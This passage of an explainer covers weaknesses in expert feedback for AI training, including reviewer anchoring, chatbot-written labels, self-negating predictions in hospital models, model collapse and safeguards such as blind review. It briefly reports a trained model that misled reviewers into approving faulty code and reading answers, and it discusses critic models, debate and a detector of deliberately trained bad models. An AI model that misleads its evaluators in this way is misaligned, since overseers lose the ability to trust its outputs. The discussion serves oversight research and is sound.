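Giving reviewers slightly more time doesn't seem to be enough. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that reviewers spent 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, against 540 on the original's, and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. Much more time should help, at least in the reading task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around fifteen minutes to read, and the reviewers had three minutes. The answer key came from three to five people who read without a time limit. But Wen and colleagues used only one time limit for each task, so they didn't measure how quickly mistakes fall as time increases.

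Many data workers say they lack time even for ordinary accuracy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 workers in the United States. Among those given time estimates for their tasks, more than half felt the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Both organisations campaign for these workers, and the respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, so they are not typical of lawyers hired at $300 an hour. But a professional paid by the task faces the same temptation to approve whatever looks right.

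Access to sources helps reviewers, but may not help enough. In Microsoft's hard cases, physicians without references were right 22% of the time, compared with 36% for those who could look things up.

Splitting the work into smaller pieces has produced better results. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), also led by Wen, describes a model that divides a faulty program into short parts that people can check and repair separately. With this help, non-experts solved a third more problems and worked about three times as fast. The method suits faults confined to one part. Checking the driver memo one paragraph at a time wouldn't reveal that its conclusion ignores an exception, because no paragraph mentions the exception.

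A second model can also criticise the work before the expert reads it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to critique code. On naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and raised fewer false alarms.

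In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to the same kind of reading questions that Wen's team used. People who couldn't read the passage picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Part of the gain probably came from seeing quotations from the passage. Even so, adding an opponent whose task is to expose false claims is a sensible safeguard against a model that argues well for a wrong answer.

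The critic should probably not be the model under review. In the persuasion experiment, the model became worse at recognising fabricated claims as training continued, and even worse when the prompt returned it to its persuasive role. A different model may miss some of the same faults, but at least the training hasn't rewarded it for them.

The firm could measure how much each of these aids helps by planting known faults in memos, as exam boards plant marked scripts, and counting how many the lawyers find with and without it. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing on code from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. The firm should therefore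 take its test faults from memos that the assistant wrote and the lawyers approved, such as the one that cited the reversed case.

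## How models influence reviewers and later data

The lawyers who approved the memo citing the reversed case might have found the reversal if they had researched the question themselves. Instead, they started from a finished draft. A feedback loop assumes that experts judge independently of the model, and that assumption can fail in three ways:

1. Anchoring: a reviewer sees the model's draft or suggested label and leans on it, as these lawyers may have done.
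2. AI-written feedback: Cole pastes two memos into a chatbot and submits its choice as a lawyer's preference.
3. Outcome feedback: the assistant warns a client that its driver looks like an employee, the client changes the contract, and no claim follows. If the developers later train on the firm's records, the original arrangement looks safe.

Each problem needs its own remedy. Hiding the draft prevents anchoring but doesn't stop Cole from opening a chatbot. Neither hiding the draft nor preventing chatbot use affects what the client does.

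### Leaning on the draft

Many of the experiments on anchoring come from medicine, where researchers can check professionals' answers against a known diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one from 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The effect is large, but it is a poor estimate for ordinary work because the first suggestions were chosen to build trust and so many of the later ones were wrong.

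More recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice moved only 67 estimates across a 25% threshold, but 38 of those changes were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more common, but it made the errors they caused larger. The paper's 7% rate of harmful changes (38 of 560) includes assessments where the advice was right, so the rate for wrong advice must be higher. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct AI feedback on X-rays raised accuracy by 13.4 points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

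*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful numbers for anyone collecting labels. In the study, 46 physicians were given 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. The following split is derived from the paper's counts.

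| Physicians' correct answers | Before seeing CORA's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 decisions | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |
| CORA right (644 decisions) | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong (92 decisions) | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians' final answers were more accurate overall, which is good for patients. They are less useful to a developer who wants to improve CORA, because only the 92 decisions in the last row contain mistakes to correct, and the final answers would have corrected about a third fewer of those mistakes.

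Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

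Professionals don't always rely on AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and that nearly all the drafts needed editing. But those clinicians could write their own replies instead, which a reviewer whose job is to approve or correct drafts can't do.

### What approved errors do to the labels

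Suppose the firm's assistant drafts 1,000 memos and 100 contain an error. The lawyers fix 60 of these and approve the other 40, so 4% of all the memos enter training with an approved error. An initial error rate of 10% is plausible. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using AI to write up consultations reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation.

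Human checking can still remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on clinical documentation, reports that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

The 40 approved errors also distort the firm's measurements. If the developers grade the original drafts against the approved versions, they find 60 errors instead of 100, and report an error rate of 6%. A later model that reproduced every approved memo would get a perfect score while being wrong in 4% of cases.

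*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this kind of inflation with 410 crowd workers, who labelled quotations from community discussions by theme, with five workers on each quotation. Among workers who didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, a majority endorsed 40% of the labels it had proposed. Among workers who did see them, the figure was 81 to 87%, depending on how the interface showed the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, measured against the majority's labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although GPT-4's labels hadn't changed.

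The suggestions also made the workers look more reliable. All five workers endorsed 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. A developer who saw only the higher agreement might think the instructions had become clearer. The suggestions didn't save time. These were crowd workers on a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less influenced.

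Anchoring accounts for only some of the firm's 40 approved errors. If lawyers working without the draft would have made the same mistake in 20 of those cases, anchoring explains only the other 20. Hiding the draft wouldn't prevent the first 20.

### Feedback written with a chatbot

Early measurements of AI-written feedback are now mainly of historical interest. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to summarise texts. They used keystrokes and an AI-text detector to estimate that 33 to 46% of the workers used language models. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated about 30% on a summarising task. Asking workers not to use models and making models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut their use by about half.

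These figures shouldn't be applied to lawyers hired at $300 an hour in 2026. Models are now much better at comparing memos, which makes the shortcut more tempting and harder to detect. But experts have more to lose if they are caught, and some employers monitor experts' computers, as the writer Katya's employer did.

Even moderate chatbot use could do a lot of damage, because reviewers who consult the same chatbot make the same mistakes. Suppose each of the firm's three lawyers independently submits the same chatbot's choice on 30% of pairs. At least two of them would then do so on about 22% of pairs (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³), so the chatbot would decide the majority vote on those pairs. The lawyers' labels would also agree more often, which the firm could mistake for quality. If the chatbot runs on the same model as the firm's assistant, that model is in effect grading its own output.

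A complete ban also has drawbacks. In the second 2023 study, model-assisted summaries were good but too similar to one another, and summaries from workers told not to use models contained fewer essential keywords. Ames should use software to check whether a court has reversed a case. The firm could allow AI for research but not for the verdict, and require lawyers to record what they used. This rule would be hard to enforce, but honest reviewers would at least know what is allowed.

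### Predictions that change the outcome

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "self-negating" for predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome.

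A hospital's successful warnings are self-negating, and they can mislead the next model. Suppose a group of patients has a 50% risk of dying without a certain treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat a share of the group equal to the predicted risk. A model that has learned from untreated patients predicts 50%, so doctors treat half the group and 30% die. The hospital retrains the model on these results, and it predicts 30%. Doctors now treat fewer patients, and 38% die. Each round follows the same formula:

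next predicted risk = 0.5 − 0.4 × current predicted risk

The predictions go from 50% to 30%, 38% and 35%, and settle at about 36%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because further retraining returns the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data don't change too much when the model changes and training has certain mathematical properties.

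The final prediction is accurate, since 36% of the group do die when doctors treat 36% of them. But it no longer shows that half the group would die untreated, which is what doctors need to know when deciding whom to treat. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that a stable model isn't necessarily desirable.

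### Hospital models retrained on their own effects

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays to simulate self-fulfilling predictions. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may offer comfort instead of treatment, and the patient may then die. The simulation assumed that the patient died every time doctors trusted such a false alarm.

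About 10% of the patients died, and the researchers set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 die and 180 of the 900 survivors get a false alarm. If doctors trust every alarm, the new records show 280 deaths instead of 100. The model raised more false alarms each time it was retrained on such records. AUC, a common accuracy measure, barely changed because it reflects only whether the model ranks patients in the right order.

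False alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less. Keeping the original training data also helped, and retraining on only the latest year's records was among the worst options. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, which seems right because many patients survive a doctor's mistake.

Successful warnings can also do harm when a model is retrained on the records that result. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with data from 130,000 patients at two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and a small share of its correct warnings saved the patient. The records then included patients who had looked likely to die but survived. The researchers retrained the model on these records, always setting it to catch 90% of deaths.

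One retraining cut specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, from 0.44 to 0.27 when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. That would raise false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The published version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), reports this as a loss of up to 39%, which is a relative figure. Results fluctuated widely, so the average over all retrainings is probably a better guide. Average specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.48, or to 0.41 when half the correct warnings saved a life.

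Successful warnings may not explain the whole loss, because the simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe died of neglect. A retrained model would have to flag more patients who look healthy to keep catching 90% of deaths.

An older model can cause this problem in a new one. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a model that warned of kidney injury prevented some deaths, which changed the mortality records. A mortality model trained on those records had a specificity of 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.63 without the earlier model.

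Hospitals need to keep retraining their models because patients and practices also change for reasons unrelated to the models. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of a model that was never updated fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while that of a model retrained weekly ended at 0.838.

Later theory is somewhat more encouraging. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, suitably adjusted retraining can recover the right ranking even when the model's influence is much stronger. It doesn't recover the right absolute numbers, so it is little help to a hospital that must decide which patients to treat. The result fits Adam and colleagues' finding that their model kept ranking patients well while raising more false alarms.

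Earlier proofs that a repeatedly retrained model settles typically assume that developers see every outcome, but a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed cases can undermine the guarantee that the model settles. The firm has the same problem if it learns the result only when clients follow its advice.

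### Losing variety

Text that a model wrote can also return as training data. Suppose 1 in 100 of the firm's memos makes an unusual but sound argument. If the model writes 100 memos at that rate, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. In that case, a new model trained only on those memos has no example of the argument to learn from. If the new model doesn't make the argument, its own memos won't provide examples for later training either. Over many rounds, rare content disappears and the output becomes more uniform. Researchers call severe cases model collapse.

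The usual reply is that developers don't have to throw away human writing. Hardt analyses a loop in which a fixed share of each round's training text, λ, comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text. The gap between the model and the human text after t rounds is:

gap = λᵗ × starting gap

If 90% of the text comes from the model, 35% of the gap remains after 10 rounds and about 10% after 22. A small but steady supply of human text is therefore enough to close most of the gap.

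However, the proof assumes unlimited data, which rules out the chance losses in the example above. With λ = 1, Hardt's idealised model never changes, but a real one can lose the unusual argument. The result is good evidence that human text corrects drift, but it doesn't show how much of it a firm needs to preserve rare arguments. Hardt also cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) to support the view that accumulating real data can stabilise these loops.

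Keeping every old model-written text slows progress, though. If the firm adds 10% human and 90% model-written text each round and discards nothing, Hardt's formula implies that going from 10 rounds to 100 closes only about a fifth of the gap left after round 10.

Expert review should make collapse less likely, because lawyers reject bad memos and add knowledge that the model lacks. But when lawyers compare two drafts, they can't choose an argument that neither one makes. A draft that Boyd has lightly edited is also still partly the model's writing, even if the firm files it under Boyd's name. The firm should keep its 500 original memos in the training data and have its lawyers write a few new ones from scratch in every round.

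### Safeguards

Asking experts to judge before they see the draft is the simplest protection against anchoring. Ames could write down the governing legal test and the likely answer, then read the memo. The physicians in the CORA experiment worked this way, and many still changed correct answers to wrong ones, so the firm needs to save both judgements. The first shows where Ames independently disagreed with the model, and the second may be the better advice for the client. Judging first may not reduce accuracy much, since *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. This safeguard doesn't work for style, only for conclusions, because Ames can't judge the memo's style without reading it.

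With blind duplicates, a second expert labels some of the same cases without seeing the model's output. The difference between the two sets of labels shows how much the model influences the first expert. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels on 40 texts, then tried working blind. The researchers went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts. This is understandable if blind work is harder, but it removed the only check on whether the annotators agreed with the model because they had seen its answer.

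Blind duplicates can be expensive. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, give a formula for the number of cases needed to detect that predictions change outcomes, which also works for comparing two error rates:

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2d²)

N is the number of cases in each group, s is the sum of the two rates and d is the difference between them. In the worked example, 4% of memos end up with the assistant's error when lawyers see the draft and 2% when they don't. Testing for that difference requires about 560 memos in each group, and even then the test would miss it about half the time. At half an hour per memo and $300 an hour, the blind group alone would cost $84,000.

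The firm can do much better by testing only questions where it knows the assistant's draft is wrong. The rates are then 40% and 20%, and the formula gives about 40 memos in each group. The full test would cost around $12,000.

Neither method helps with outcome feedback, which requires a comparison group whose care the model hasn't influenced. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose that a hospital calculate no risk score for a random group of patients, treat them following ordinary best practice, and train the next model only on their data. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If a hospital retrained the model on all patients, the warning signs would look harmless because aspirin had protected women who had them.

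The women in the comparison group lose the benefit of the score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. Under the researchers' assumptions, the total loss grows as the population to the power of two thirds, so the loss per person falls by about half when the population is ten times larger. The researchers argue that the alternatives are worse because everyone gets less accurate predictions. That argument is reasonable when the benefit is modest and the population is large, but withholding a warning that clearly saves lives would be hard to defend. The firm's choice is easier because it would lose only time if its lawyers answered 1 question in 20 without the assistant.

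For each label, developers should record which model version wrote the draft, whether the expert saw that draft before judging, what other AI tools the expert used, and whether anyone acted on the prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Vaid recommending that health systems track the patients whom predictions affect. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) notes that most proposed remedies depend on this information.

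Records alone don't repair the labels. When Vaid and colleagues gave the retrained model information on which patients had received an intervention, or removed those patients from the data, specificity didn't fully recover. But records are easy to keep and very hard to reconstruct later, so the firm should mark its 500 original memos as human-written now, before lawyers start saving edited drafts in the same folder.
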